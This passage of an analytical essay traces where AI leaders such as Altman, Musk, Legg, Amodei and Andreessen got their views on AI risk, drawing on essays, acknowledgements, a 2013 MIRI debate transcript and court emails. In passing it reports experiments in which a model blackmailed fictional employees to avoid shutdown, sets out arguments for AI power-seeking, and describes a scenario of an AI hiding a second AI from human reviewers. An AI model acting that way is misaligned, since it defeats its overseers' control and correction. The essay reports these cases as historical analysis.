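In February 2023, Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He wrote that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind find funding when few people took the subject seriously, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing, since Yudkowsky wants the research to stop, but he was also making a specific claim about influence. This slightly strengthens the case that leaders were influenced by their peers, although Altman credited Yudkowsky with creating interest in AGI rather than fear of it.

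His essays from that year use the philosophers' language but don't name them. In "Planning for AGI and beyond", he wrote that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". Bostrom popularised the term "existential risk", but when he and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international inspectorate for superintelligence a few months later, they explained the danger by comparing AI with nuclear energy and synthetic biology, which most readers already knew to be dangerous.

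By 2025 the tone was much sunnier. In "Reflections" and "Three Observations", Altman (2025) looked forward to a "glorious future" in which everyone would have "access to unlimited genius". In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" and put solving the alignment problem first on his list of things to do. None of the three essays names a philosopher. "Takeoff", the period in which AI rapidly surpasses human abilities, and "alignment", getting AI to want what people want, both come from earlier writing on AI risk. But by then the whole industry used these words, so they are poor evidence of what Altman had read.

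In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger from the rationalist community, accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. Altman had expressed much the same view in his second post of 2015, where he wrote that the good outcome was, in his opinion, "not the default case".

Altman rarely cites any author. The people he singles out in "Reflections" are Ron Conway and Brian Chesky, who helped him through the weekend when OpenAI's board fired him. If he would probably have named no philosopher whatever he thought of them, his silence is almost no evidence that he dropped their names on purpose, perhaps because they had become embarrassing. In *Our principles* (2026), he again named no thinker, but he promised that many things people had only dreamed about "in sci-fi" could become real. A few weeks earlier, a columnist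 for Ars Technica had complained in *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) that his statements often read like a teenager's first science fiction novel.

In November 2026, Altman and Brockman asked for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that an AI far too advanced for people to understand "may also be beyond our control", even if its alignment were perfect. The 2015 post described a different danger, a machine that did not care about people. The AI in the 2026 warning might care about people a great deal and still leave them unable to follow or correct what it did. So even if the 2015 argument came from Bostrom's book, that would not show that Altman took his present view from it.

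He had mentioned Yudkowsky again the month before, this time to disagree. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, he told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) summarises them:

- an international inspectorate, which Altman prefers;
- the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, in which the main laboratories merge or pool their research;
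- the "Eliezer plan", in which one company gets self-improving AI first and uses its wealth to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on.

Altman called the last of these three paths terrible. *Altman Proposes Three "Endgame Paths" for AI* (Long, 2026), a report for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, adds that Altman said he had included it only for completeness. Some employees took the path's name as a dig at Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has ties to some of its central figures.

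The detail about the chips is good evidence that Altman, or someone around him, knows Yudkowsky's work, since such an odd image is unlikely to have occurred to Altman independently. In 2022, Yudkowsky used burning all the world's GPUs as an example of the drastic act that might be needed to stop somebody from building a lethal AI, though he said he was not recommending it. His example was about preventing a catastrophe, whereas in Altman's version the company crushes its competitors. Few people who knew only Altman's version would guess that Yudkowsky has campaigned for everyone to stop.

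Altman also adjusts how he labels himself to suit his audience. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that on a December podcast Altman called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who had found it hard to accept that AI needs limits. One of the hosts, Ben Horowitz, co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz with Marc Andreessen, one of the best-known accelerationists. Listeners who dislike regulation may be more receptive to the case for it when it comes from someone who claims to share their dislike. One of OpenAI's teams similarly chose a reference to suit a political audience. Its post *Introducing AI Futures*, which launched a blog on how free societies should adapt to AI, opens with James Madison's doubts about whether "parchment barriers" can restrain power.

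### Musk's reading, and what he feared before it

In August 2014, a month after *Superintelligence* came out, Elon Musk tweeted that it was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He had expressed concern about AI before the book came out, although people sometimes date his fear of it to that August. In June he had told CNBC that he invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on a possible danger, and had mentioned *The Terminator*. Maureen Dowd, in a 2017 article for *Vanity Fair*, describes a conversation from before Google bought DeepMind, in which Musk told Hassabis that people needed a colony on Mars in case AI turned on them. Hassabis replied that the AI would simply follow them there.

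The claim that Musk's fear began with the book therefore fails a hoop test. He could have seen an advance copy or read Bostrom's earlier papers, but his fear can be explained without either, since he had seen the films and knew people who were building AI. He may still have found better reasons in the book for a fear he already had, and it was certainly a more respectable work to recommend than *The Terminator*.

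In August 2022, about two weeks before MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* went on sale in the United States, Musk tweeted that it was "a close match for my philosophy". Taken literally, this means the book matched a philosophy he already had, and two philosophies can match without either having come from the other. Critics often quote the tweet as evidence that longtermists shaped his views, which is almost the opposite of its literal meaning.

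Musk had also described an earlier source for this view. In a 2017 interview with *Rolling Stone*, he said that Asimov's *Foundation* novels had taught him to act in ways likely to prolong civilisation, and to make a dark age less likely and shorter. In the novels, a mathematician foresees the fall of a galactic empire and founds a colony to cut the ensuing dark age from 30,000 years to 1,000. Musk's lesson is close to longtermism, and he could have picked it up decades before the word existed. His account is flattering, and nobody can check how much the novels influenced him as a boy. But he gave it five years before he praised MacAskill, so he did not invent it to explain the tweet.

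Some of Musk's hopes also came from fiction. SpaceX named its landing platforms after starships in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which enormously intelligent machines look after contented humans. xAI said it modelled its chatbot Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Musk tends to describe the danger in religious language. In 2014 he compared building AI to "summoning the demon", and Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes his description of superintelligence as "basically a digital god". This imagery probably did not come from Bostrom, who argued that a dangerous machine might have a goal as dull as making paperclips.

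O'Sullivan (2025) offers a more suspicious explanation in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, arguing that technology's "prophets" present a godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Musk's imagery would help with that, but it would come just as naturally to a sincere man who had read a lot of science fiction.

### Legg and Hassabis

Shane Legg is the hardest of these leaders to explain by effective altruism, because his concern is older than the movement. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), develops a mathematical definition of intelligence that he had worked out with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter:

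Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment it might face. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. By this measure, an agent is intelligent if it does well across a very wide range of tasks.

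The formula doesn't measure kindness or wisdom. An agent could score extremely well while pursuing rewards that people would hate, which is close to what Bostrom later called the orthogonality thesis. Legg ended his doctoral thesis by warning that a superintelligent machine would have nearly absolute power and that people should prepare carefully for it. After years of work on this definition, he could have reached that warning without a philosopher's help.

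Legg was not necessarily independent of other writers, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both published on the danger by then. In 2011, he answered questions from Alexander Kruel on LessWrong. He put the chance that humans would go extinct within a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said that nobody had a good estimate. He also ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Kruel wrote the questions, so the interview's rationalist vocabulary is weak evidence about Legg's own thinking. But Legg clearly knew the community and took it seriously enough to reply.

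Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he came to expect AGI by about 2028 after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* around 2001. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, argued from the steady growth of computing power that machines would match human intelligence within a few decades, and he was delighted by the prospect. Legg seems to have taken the date from Kurzweil but to have worried about AGI for his own reasons.

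The philosophers Hassabis names have little to do with AI risk. In interviews he has named Immanuel Kant, for the idea that the mind shapes the reality we experience, and Baruch Spinoza, who identified God with nature, so that understanding the universe becomes almost a religious act. He also admires Banks's Culture novels as a picture of how well life with AGI might go. These choices help explain why he wants to build AI to do science, but they don't explain his fear of extinction. If he took that fear from another person, Legg is a much more likely source, because they founded a company together when hardly anyone else was discussing AGI.

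### What Amodei credits, and what he leaves anonymous

Amodei (2026) makes the most convincing acknowledgement of influence by any of these leaders in a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology*. He quotes Bill Joy's warning that new technologies would put mass destruction "within reach of individuals or small groups", and takes a section title, "A surprising and terrible empowerment", from the same passage. In the footnote, he writes that he read Joy's essay when it came out 25 years earlier (he would have been a teenager) and that it had "a profound impact on me".

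Amodei develops Joy's idea. Until now, he writes, the people able to release a plague have mostly been highly trained scientists with good careers, who have little wish to. A disturbed loner may have the wish but lacks the skill. An AI that could guide anyone through the work would give the loner a virologist's abilities, so lack of skill would no longer protect us. Amodei disagrees with Joy about relinquishment, which he considers too pessimistic. The date, personal recollection and disagreement he includes suggest that he didn't cite Joy merely as a safe name, a respected engineer with no connection to effective altruism.

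Amodei's essay may also draw on Joy in its use of Carl Sagan. It begins with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". Near the end, Amodei imagines thousands of worlds facing the same test, and credits *Contact* again. Joy's essay quotes a very similar passage from Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot*, in which many civilisations gain the power to destroy themselves and only some survive. Amodei may have found the idea in Joy's essay, or he may have read Sagan directly. Toby Ord drew on Sagan too, so a resemblance between Amodei and the longtermists on this point could come from a shared source.

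Kurzweil also influenced Joy. He gave Joy a draft of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the book from which Legg took his forecast. The draft alarmed Joy, who then wrote the essay that impressed Amodei. Effective altruism played no part in these influences.

Amodei treats the argument about AI seeking power quite differently. He notes that it goes back at least 20 years, but he does not attribute it to anyone. His version has three steps:

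1. A company trains a model on a huge variety of tasks.
2. Gaining power helps with most of them.
3. The model learns a general habit of seeking power, which it then applies to the real world at humanity's expense.

Amodei describes a modified version of instrumental convergence, in which the model picks up a habit in training instead of working out each time what would serve its goal.

Amodei rejects the conclusion that this must happen. He thinks people who hold it have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument" for a proof, and have assumed that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Real models, he says, absorb many humanlike motives and personalities from the text they learn from. But he worries that a model could go wrong in some stranger way, such as concluding that it is inside a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else, or copying the many science fiction stories in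 which AI rebels. As evidence, he cites Anthropic's own experiments, in some of which the company's model Claude blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down. Wherever Amodei first encountered the fear, he now has evidence for it that Bostrom did not have in 2014.

Amodei does not name the people he disagrees with most sharply. He asks readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means believing that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He blames sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 for a political backlash against safety. But in a footnote he names the computer scientist Yann LeCun as someone who holds the opposite extreme view, that AI could never turn on people.

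Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that "doomerism" is a slur and that calling people "quasi-religious" lowers their status without answering their arguments. He thinks powerful economic interests organised the backlash. He also finds it ironic that Amodei, who opens his essay with *Contact* and whose company is called Anthropic, complains that others sound like religion or science fiction. Mowshowitz concedes that his own side made mistakes, including the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development. He quotes another critic, Harlan Stewart, who says that Amodei keeps "plausible deniability" by never specifying whom he means. This complaint is fair, because without a name readers cannot look up what the supposed doomers wrote and check whether Amodei has described it correctly.

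Yudkowsky, at least, rejects the description. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, he writes that the number of goals makes no difference. An AI that values paperclips, staples and giant clocks can add up the value of all three, and it will still get a higher total if it controls more steel. He says theorists talk about a single goal only because it is easier to explain.

Yudkowsky is right about the arithmetic, but he does not fully answer Amodei. The AI might value leaving people in charge, in which case seizing the steel could lower the total. Mowshowitz allows for this when he says that power helps with any goal "it does not directly contradict". The main disagreement is whether training can reliably give an AI values that rule out taking over and that last as it becomes more capable. Amodei thinks there is a good chance of this. Mowshowitz expects a sufficiently advanced AI to lose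 its humanlike quirks and act increasingly like the machine in the theory.

### Andreessen's patron saints

Marc Andreessen invests in AI companies but does not run a frontier developer. He is probably the most prominent opponent of the idea that AI could end humanity. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) names far more thinkers than anything by Altman or Amodei. It ends with a list of more than 50 "patron saints", including the economists Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman, Friedrich Nietzsche, the accelerationist philosopher Nick Land, and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel.

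Andreessen calls AI "our Philosopher's Stone", after the substance that alchemists hoped would turn lead into gold. Mowshowitz considers this a far better example of quasi-religious talk than anything said by people worried about AI. Andreessen also writes that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He names "existential risk" as an enemy, along with sustainability and tech ethics, in a list of ideas that he says have demoralised society for six decades.

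The manifesto contains no argument about whether a machine would resist shutdown, but Andreessen had made one that June in "Why AI Will Save the World". He wrote that AI is code that people build, own and control, so the idea that it will decide to kill everyone is a "category error", and that many believers in this idea resemble an apocalyptic cult. This would be a good reply to someone who thought computers might become angry, but it does not address Omohundro's argument, in which a chess machine resists shutdown without any anger.

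Some of the patron saints on Andreessen's list would have made poor allies on AI risk. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the word "singularity", wrote in 1993 that superhuman machines could cause the physical extinction of the human race. Bertrand Russell spent his last decades warning that nuclear weapons could end humanity. The list also includes Kurzweil, even though his book had frightened Joy. Andreessen evidently did not pick them for their views on extinction, so the list is a misleading guide to where he got his beliefs about AI risk.

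### Why they cited whom they cited

The five reasons for naming a thinker fit these cases with different degrees of confidence:

| Citation | Best-fitting reason | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Altman on Bostrom, 2015 | Recording a debt | He may have learned the argument from friends and offered the book as further reading |
| Altman's "Eliezer plan", 2026 | Marking distance | Only second-hand accounts of the talk are public |
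| Musk on Bostrom, 2014 | Persuading outsiders | The book may also have strengthened a fear he already had |
| Musk on MacAskill, 2022 | Borrowing authority | He hardly needed it, and may just have liked the book |
| Legg on Kurzweil, 2023 | Recording a debt | He was recalling something from about 20 years earlier |
| Amodei on Joy, 2026 | Recording a debt | Joy is also a convenient name |
| Amodei on Sagan, 2026 | Persuading outsiders | He may have admired Sagan since childhood |
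| Andreessen's patron saints, 2023 | Recruiting admirers | Some of them probably did shape his economics |

Hassabis's remarks about Kant and Spinoza do not belong in the table, because he was not using them to support a claim about risk.

Amodei's failure to attribute the power-seeking argument is harder to classify. The argument has had many contributors, and a general reader may not care who they were. But he credits Joy in detail in the same essay, so the omission is stronger evidence than it would be from Altman. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that there was an 80% chance he would leave the argument unattributed if he wanted to keep his distance from people like Yudkowsky, and a 40% chance if he did not. The omission would then double the odds that he wanted the distance. This is only weak evidence, though his use of "doomerism" a few pages earlier points the same way.

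## Acknowledgements, drafts and a recorded debate

In 2026, Amodei named no source for the argument about power-seeking, but he had heard it from Yudkowsky in person. On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky told him that dangerous intermediate goals would keep popping up in any powerful AI, like moles in whack-a-mole. Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recorded the conversation and published a 62-page transcript.

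Yudkowsky and MIRI's director, Muehlhauser, hosted the debate and took part in it with three visitors: Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Amodei, then a postdoctoral biophysicist there. (Karnofsky later married Amodei's sister and went to work at Anthropic.) In its summary of the debate, MIRI (2014) called all three visitors "members of the effective altruism community", a description of Amodei that came from MIRI rather than from him.

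The 2013 transcript is valuable because Amodei then had no AI company to promote and no job in the field. He writes at the start of his September 2026 essay, reposted by Mark (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that he has worked on AI for the last twelve years, which means since about 2014. The theory that he began talking about AI catastrophe to market Anthropic therefore fails a hoop test, although he could since have acquired commercial reasons to keep talking about it.

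MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript, partly for brevity and partly to protect people's privacy. It is still a good guide to the positions people took, but an argument shouldn't depend on its exact wording.

### What Amodei disputed in 2013

Karnofsky began by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told each other that MIRI's strategy was bad. MIRI wanted to design a "Friendly AI" to be safe from the start, with something close to mathematical proof that it would keep its goals when it rewrote its own code. Amodei doubted that this was necessary. He pointed out that engineers already used vision systems whose inner workings they couldn't follow, and he didn't see why an AI containing such parts had to be dangerous.

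Yudkowsky's main example was an AI that makes people smile. At first it can do this only by making them happy. Its programmers watch it succeed 10,000 times and conclude that it wants people to be happy. But its real goal is smiles, so once it is powerful enough to produce them directly, it covers the world in smiling faces.

Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI", according to the transcript from MIRI. He said it would need a detailed understanding of what makes people happy to make them smile at all, yet its programmers had somehow given it an extremely brittle goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between happiness and a smiley face perfectly well, and that the programmers would be the ones who had misunderstood. He added that a false belief tends to get corrected because it leads to failed predictions, but a bad goal does not, since an AI that wants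 smiles can predict everything correctly and still want them.

The summary records that Amodei and Steinhardt found this class of failure implausible. That word is probably Steinhardt's, since he drafted their side of the summary, though everyone approved it before publication. Amodei conceded more in the conversation, saying that a change of circumstances "might very well" bring out bad values in an AI, particularly a badly designed one. But he argued that many such AIs would also misunderstand the world and fail before they could threaten anybody. His example was an AI trained inside a game that gets out with false beliefs about everything else. Yudkowsky answered that an AI must work to be safe, but can work without being safe.

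Amodei also accepted that a paperclip maximiser was possible. He called the thesis logically consistent and "correct within its assumptions", and expected the whole field would agree if someone put it that way. He was disputing a forecast about which AIs people would actually build.

Much of the remaining argument was about whether people could spot a dangerous plan before an AI carried it out. Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI to design a protein factory that would cure malaria. A second, smaller AI is buried in the design, with a label like "malaria cure efficiency enhancer", and the explanation is so hard to follow that people give up and build the factory anyway. Amodei thought that tools for displaying the AI's reasoning ought to catch this, because the AI would make different predictions for a world with the second AI than for a world without it. Yudkowsky conceded that if Friendly AI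 turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because it was easier to see inside an AI than he thought. Amodei called this the "linchpin" of their disagreement.

### How his views compare in 2026

Mowshowitz found Amodei's January 2026 essay "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work". The 2013 debate mostly supports this. Amodei's objection in 2026 to stories about AIs with one narrow goal is much the same as his complaint in the debate about the smiling faces.

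There is a closer match too. In 2013 he listed three ways an AI might come to have human values:

- Programmers could write down a function that captures them.
- The AI could learn them from people's feedback on its proposals.
- The AI could develop in such a way that it was never far from human values to begin with.

Yudkowsky was very sceptical of the last of these. In 2026 Amodei argued that something like it had happened, because models absorb humanlike motives from their training text.

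But his views on some points have changed a lot. In 2013 he found the AI that escaped from a game reassuring, because its false beliefs would make it fail. When he imagined an AI that mistakes the world for a video game in 2026, he thought the false belief made it dangerous. He may not have remembered the earlier example, since a footnote to the essay mentions *Ender's Game*, a novel with a similar plot. Either way, he no longer seems to expect an AI's mistakes to disable it before they become dangerous.

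Amodei has also changed his mind about politics. In 2013, he and Karnofsky thought it relatively easy to get people to act on safety. Amodei mentioned that NASA took asteroids seriously, and believed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. Yudkowsky expected governments not to understand AI at all. In January 2026, Amodei called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to impose any restraints on it. He blamed the money at stake, not a lack of understanding, but his conclusion is now much closer to Yudkowsky's.

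His view of biology changed in a similar way. In 2013 he said that people at DARPA were more worried about it than he thought was justified, but it is now the kind of misuse he fears most. The 2013 remark suggests that Bill Joy's essay did not leave him steadily alarmed about biology from 2000 onwards, although he could have been deeply impressed by the essay and still thought DARPA overcautious.

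In 2013 Amodei and Steinhardt thought it should not be too hard to examine the inside of an AI that answers questions. Anthropic's researchers can now pick out tens of millions of "features", patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas people can recognise. But in a September 2026 essay Amodei acknowledged that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*). So work on the question he had picked out as the most important has been harder than he expected. In the same essay he proposed that companies slow down their most advanced research, although in January he had called the idea of substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable".

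The debate is strong evidence that Amodei knew Yudkowsky's arguments by 2013, but he spent most of it objecting to them, so it is little evidence that they convinced him. He even said that the value of Friendly AI as a separate field was part of what they were there to debate. When Amodei explains his later views, he cites his company's experiments on its models and years of watching policymakers reject modest rules, rather than Yudkowsky's arguments.

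### Who read Altman's drafts in 2015

About sixteen months later, Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of his two posts on machine intelligence. Three of them, Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Dario Amodei, had taken part in the debate, and Altman singled out Amodei with the words "especially Dario". The others included Patrick Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe, and colleagues from Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran.

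Altman explained what difference his readers made, whereas a line of thanks normally shows only that someone read a draft. He had planned to write only the second post, about regulation, but showing people drafts made him realise that he also needed a first post about why machine intelligence was dangerous.

They may even have suggested Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which the post recommends. Muehlhauser said in the 2013 debate that he was starting a reading group on a nearly complete draft of the book, about nine months before it came out. He could also have supplied the post's uncredited reference to AI-in-a-box experiments, since he worked with Yudkowsky. Both are guesses, because Altman did not say what any particular reader contributed.

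The thanks also bear on whether Altman learned the argument from Bostrom's book or from his peers. The first post alone, with illustrative numbers, left the book somewhat ahead. Suppose there was a 40% chance that he would thank readers like these if he had learned the argument mainly from peers, a 20% chance if he had learned it from the book, and a 10% chance if he had got it from fiction or his own studies. Multiplying these into the earlier scores gives:

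| Main route | Earlier score | Chance of these thanks | New score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's book | 0.0432 | 20% | 0.00864 | 38% |
| Peers | 0.0336 | 40% | 0.01344 | 60% |
| Science fiction | 0.0006 | 10% | 0.00006 | under 1% |
| Own studies | 0.0032 | 10% | 0.00032 | 1% |

Peers therefore become a more likely source of Altman's fear than the book, but only if we assume he was twice as likely to thank them if he had learned from them. That assumption could well be wrong, because someone who became worried from reading Bostrom alone might then have looked for experts to check his draft and found the same three people. Altman was already calling for regulation when he showed them the draft, so their comments on it can't have been the source of his fear, though earlier conversations with them could have been. Advice given at the drafting stage may also matter less,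 as it does with academics' references.

### A draft with the edits showing

Altman sent a draft of his 2023 post "Planning for AGI and beyond" to Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time. Soares later published his comments alongside the draft and final versions of each passage he had commented on, which makes this a rare case where we can see what a reader of a draft changed.

He covered 23 passages. Altman left eight of them unchanged, reworded or trimmed fourteen, and deleted one altogether. Sorting them by what Soares had said gives a useful comparison:

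| Soares's comment on the draft | Unchanged | Reworded or trimmed | Deleted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only | 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| A doubt, criticism or suggestion | 4 | 9 | 1 | 14 |
| All passages | 8 | 14 | 1 | 23 |

Altman changed 10 of the 14 passages that Soares questioned (71%) and 5 of the 9 that Soares simply liked (56%). The likelihood ratio is only about 1.3, and with so few passages the difference could easily be chance. Altman was revising the whole document anyway, so the fact that he edited a sentence after Soares criticised it is very little evidence that Soares was the reason, and the new wording is more informative.

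Several edits do fit the comments. The draft defined "aligned" models as ones that reliably follow their users' intentions. Soares objected that this approach would not address much of the work needed to stop AI from killing everyone, and Altman cut the definition. The draft proposed releasing weaker systems first to "avoid" a situation where humanity has one chance to get things right. Soares doubted that this would help, and the final text has "minimize" instead. Soares also had qualms about making AGI "an amplifier of human will". Altman changed this to "an amplifier of humanity", which Soares then said sounded designed for applause.

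Altman's draft of OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that progress on safety and progress on capabilities often have to go together. Soares agreed that they were connected, but objected that capabilities were far ahead, and that if developers kept to the current ratio between the two, "or even a slightly better one", everyone would die. The final version adds a sentence to the end of this passage: "it's important that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases."

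Soares very probably influenced this change. The new sentence is in the passage he commented on, answers his objection and uses his word, "ratio". However, Altman also thanked nine other people by name for reviewing drafts, along with the OpenAI team. The nine included Karnofsky again, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had left OpenAI, and Helen Toner, who sat on its board and studied AI policy. Any of them might have made the same point, since people worried about AI risk had been saying for years that safety research needed to catch up.

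Even if the sentence came straight from Soares, it doesn't express his view. Altman adopted the ratio Soares cared about, of safety progress to capabilities progress, but left out how much it had to increase. If safety research currently advances one step for every ten steps in capabilities, an improvement to 1.1 steps would satisfy the sentence. Soares had said that everyone would still die if the ratio were only slightly better.

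Soares thought Altman had deleted and rephrased text "so as to admit more models (sometimes including mine)", meaning more views of how AI might go. He did not think Altman had engaged with the arguments enough to change his mind on the important disagreements. Soares partly blamed himself for being too polite and added much blunter versions of his comments. In one, he wrote that OpenAI looked likely to be on track "to get everyone killed".

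The unchanged passages support Soares's judgement of how much Altman listened, though Soares was a disappointed reviewer, not an impartial one, and could see only what Altman wrote, not what he thought. Four passages that Soares doubted stayed unchanged, and three of them are about the benefits of a gradual or slow transition to AGI. Soares thought that releasing systems gradually would do little to prevent a sudden jump at the end. Altman was willing to soften less central claims, but he kept the strategy of a gradual transition, which was close to the centre of OpenAI's plans.

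The comparison is incomplete because Soares reproduced only the passages he had commented on and, at Altman's request, redacted some or all of the draft text in five passages, including the one that Altman deleted. The final post calls for independent audits and suggests that the most advanced developers may need to limit how fast they increase their computing power, but the comparison does not show who proposed either idea.

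### What a thank-you proves

Amodei thanked eight people by name, as well as many of Anthropic's staff, for comments on drafts of his January 2026 essay. One was Nick Beckstead, a philosopher whose 2013 doctoral thesis on the overwhelming importance of the far future is one of the founding texts of longtermism. He later worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, and ran the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Another was Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, originally part of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and then moved to DeepMind. Dafoe was already working there when he reviewed Altman's 2023 post, so the leaders of two of DeepMind's competitors have shown him drafts.

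This is strong evidence that Amodei was in touch with longtermists as recently as 2026 and valued their comments, but much weaker evidence that they gave him his opinions. The others he thanked include Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who studies AI and work, and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who warns about engineered pandemics. The essay has long passages on both subjects, and Amodei seems to have sent it to people who could catch his mistakes.

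Altman's choice of readers has changed more. In *Three Observations*, his optimistic 2025 essay, he singled out Josh Achiam, Boaz Barak and Aleksander Madry for thanks. All three worked at OpenAI, which has since introduced Achiam as its chief futurist. Altman named nobody from MIRI or Open Philanthropy. He may have lost interest in what people there thought, but by then he also employed many people who knew the subject, unlike in early 2015.

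Thanking critics can also be good publicity. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared Altman's 2023 post to an imaginary ExxonMobil statement on climate change. In that statement, the company says it has listened at length to the world's top environmentalists and will do everything they recommend, once climate change becomes a real threat. Such a company might please environmentalists by consulting them while it continued to drill for oil.

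An acknowledgement is good evidence of contact, and an early draft can sometimes show who changed a sentence, but both are weak evidence of what the author believes. Altman thanked Soares in the same plain list as everyone else. If Soares had never published his comments, a historian could easily have taken his name there as a sign that he and Altman agreed.

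## Private letters and sworn testimony

Altman and Amodei wrote their essays and acknowledgments for publication, so a leader who only pretended to fear AI could have written much the same things. Pretending is harder and less useful in a diary or a message to a close colleague. A leader who also expresses the fear there is more likely to be sincere, while laughing at it there is close to proof of insincerity. Comparing private statements with public ones is therefore the strongest test of sincerity that relies on words alone.

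Comparing private with public statements could show whether leaders exaggerate a danger or play it down. Those who exaggerate it to make their products sound powerful would be calmer in private, while those who play it down to protect their products would be more worried in private. The best-known corporate example is of playing down a danger.

### ExxonMobil's memos and advertisements

Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared 187 documents from the oil company ExxonMobil and its predecessors, Exxon and Mobil. The documents ranged from internal memos to "advertorials", paid advertisements in The New York Times that resembled opinion pieces. Supran and Oreskes classified each document by whether it acknowledged that climate change is real and human-caused, expressed doubt about this, or did both.

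| Kind of document | Number | Number taking a position | Share of those that acknowledged climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Eighty-one percent of the advertorials that took a position expressed only doubt. In an internal briefing in 1982, Exxon estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air could warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1°C. In a 1997 advertorial, Mobil told readers that scientists could not predict with certainty whether temperatures would rise.

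Some doubt was reasonable in 1982, so Supran and Oreskes excused doubts that warming was real up to 1990 and doubts that humans were causing it up to 1995, the years when the United Nations' climate panel first reached those conclusions. The 80% for internal documents depends heavily on this allowance. Without it, 3 of the 18 internal documents count as plainly acknowledging climate change and 11 count as mixed.

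The dates are another problem, because nearly all the internal documents come from before 1990 and the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004. Some of the gap could therefore reflect changes in the science. Exxon and Mobil were also separate companies until 1999, so an Exxon memo can't show what Mobil's managers believed. But company scientists were publishing papers that contradicted the advertorials during the years the advertorials ran. And in 1995 Mobil helped to write an industry primer that described the climate contrarians' arguments as unconvincing, two years before it paid to print its own doubts about climate science. These comparisons are the most persuasive, because the company and the period are roughly the same and the audience is different.

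### What Musk's lawsuit made public

Nobody has done a study like this for the AI companies. The closest equivalent to ExxonMobil's memos is the evidence from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk had given OpenAI at least $38 million. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable mission to enrich themselves. He sought $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust and asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune (2026).

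The trial began in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026 and lasted three weeks. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but on 18 May Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* points out that the jurors did not reject his argument on its merits, so the verdict doesn't show whether OpenAI's founders were sincere.

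The emails are more useful. *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation on LessWrong, combines those in the court exhibits with those OpenAI published in its own defence. The longest of the company's posts, OpenAI (2024), has some passages blacked out. OpenAI's copies also differ slightly from the exhibits. In one 2017 exchange, OpenAI's copy shows Altman replying to Musk in the same minute, when he actually replied the next morning. These errors don't change what anyone meant. A more serious problem is that both sides chose emails to win an argument and had no reason to choose a representative sample.

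### Altman's emails to Musk in 2015

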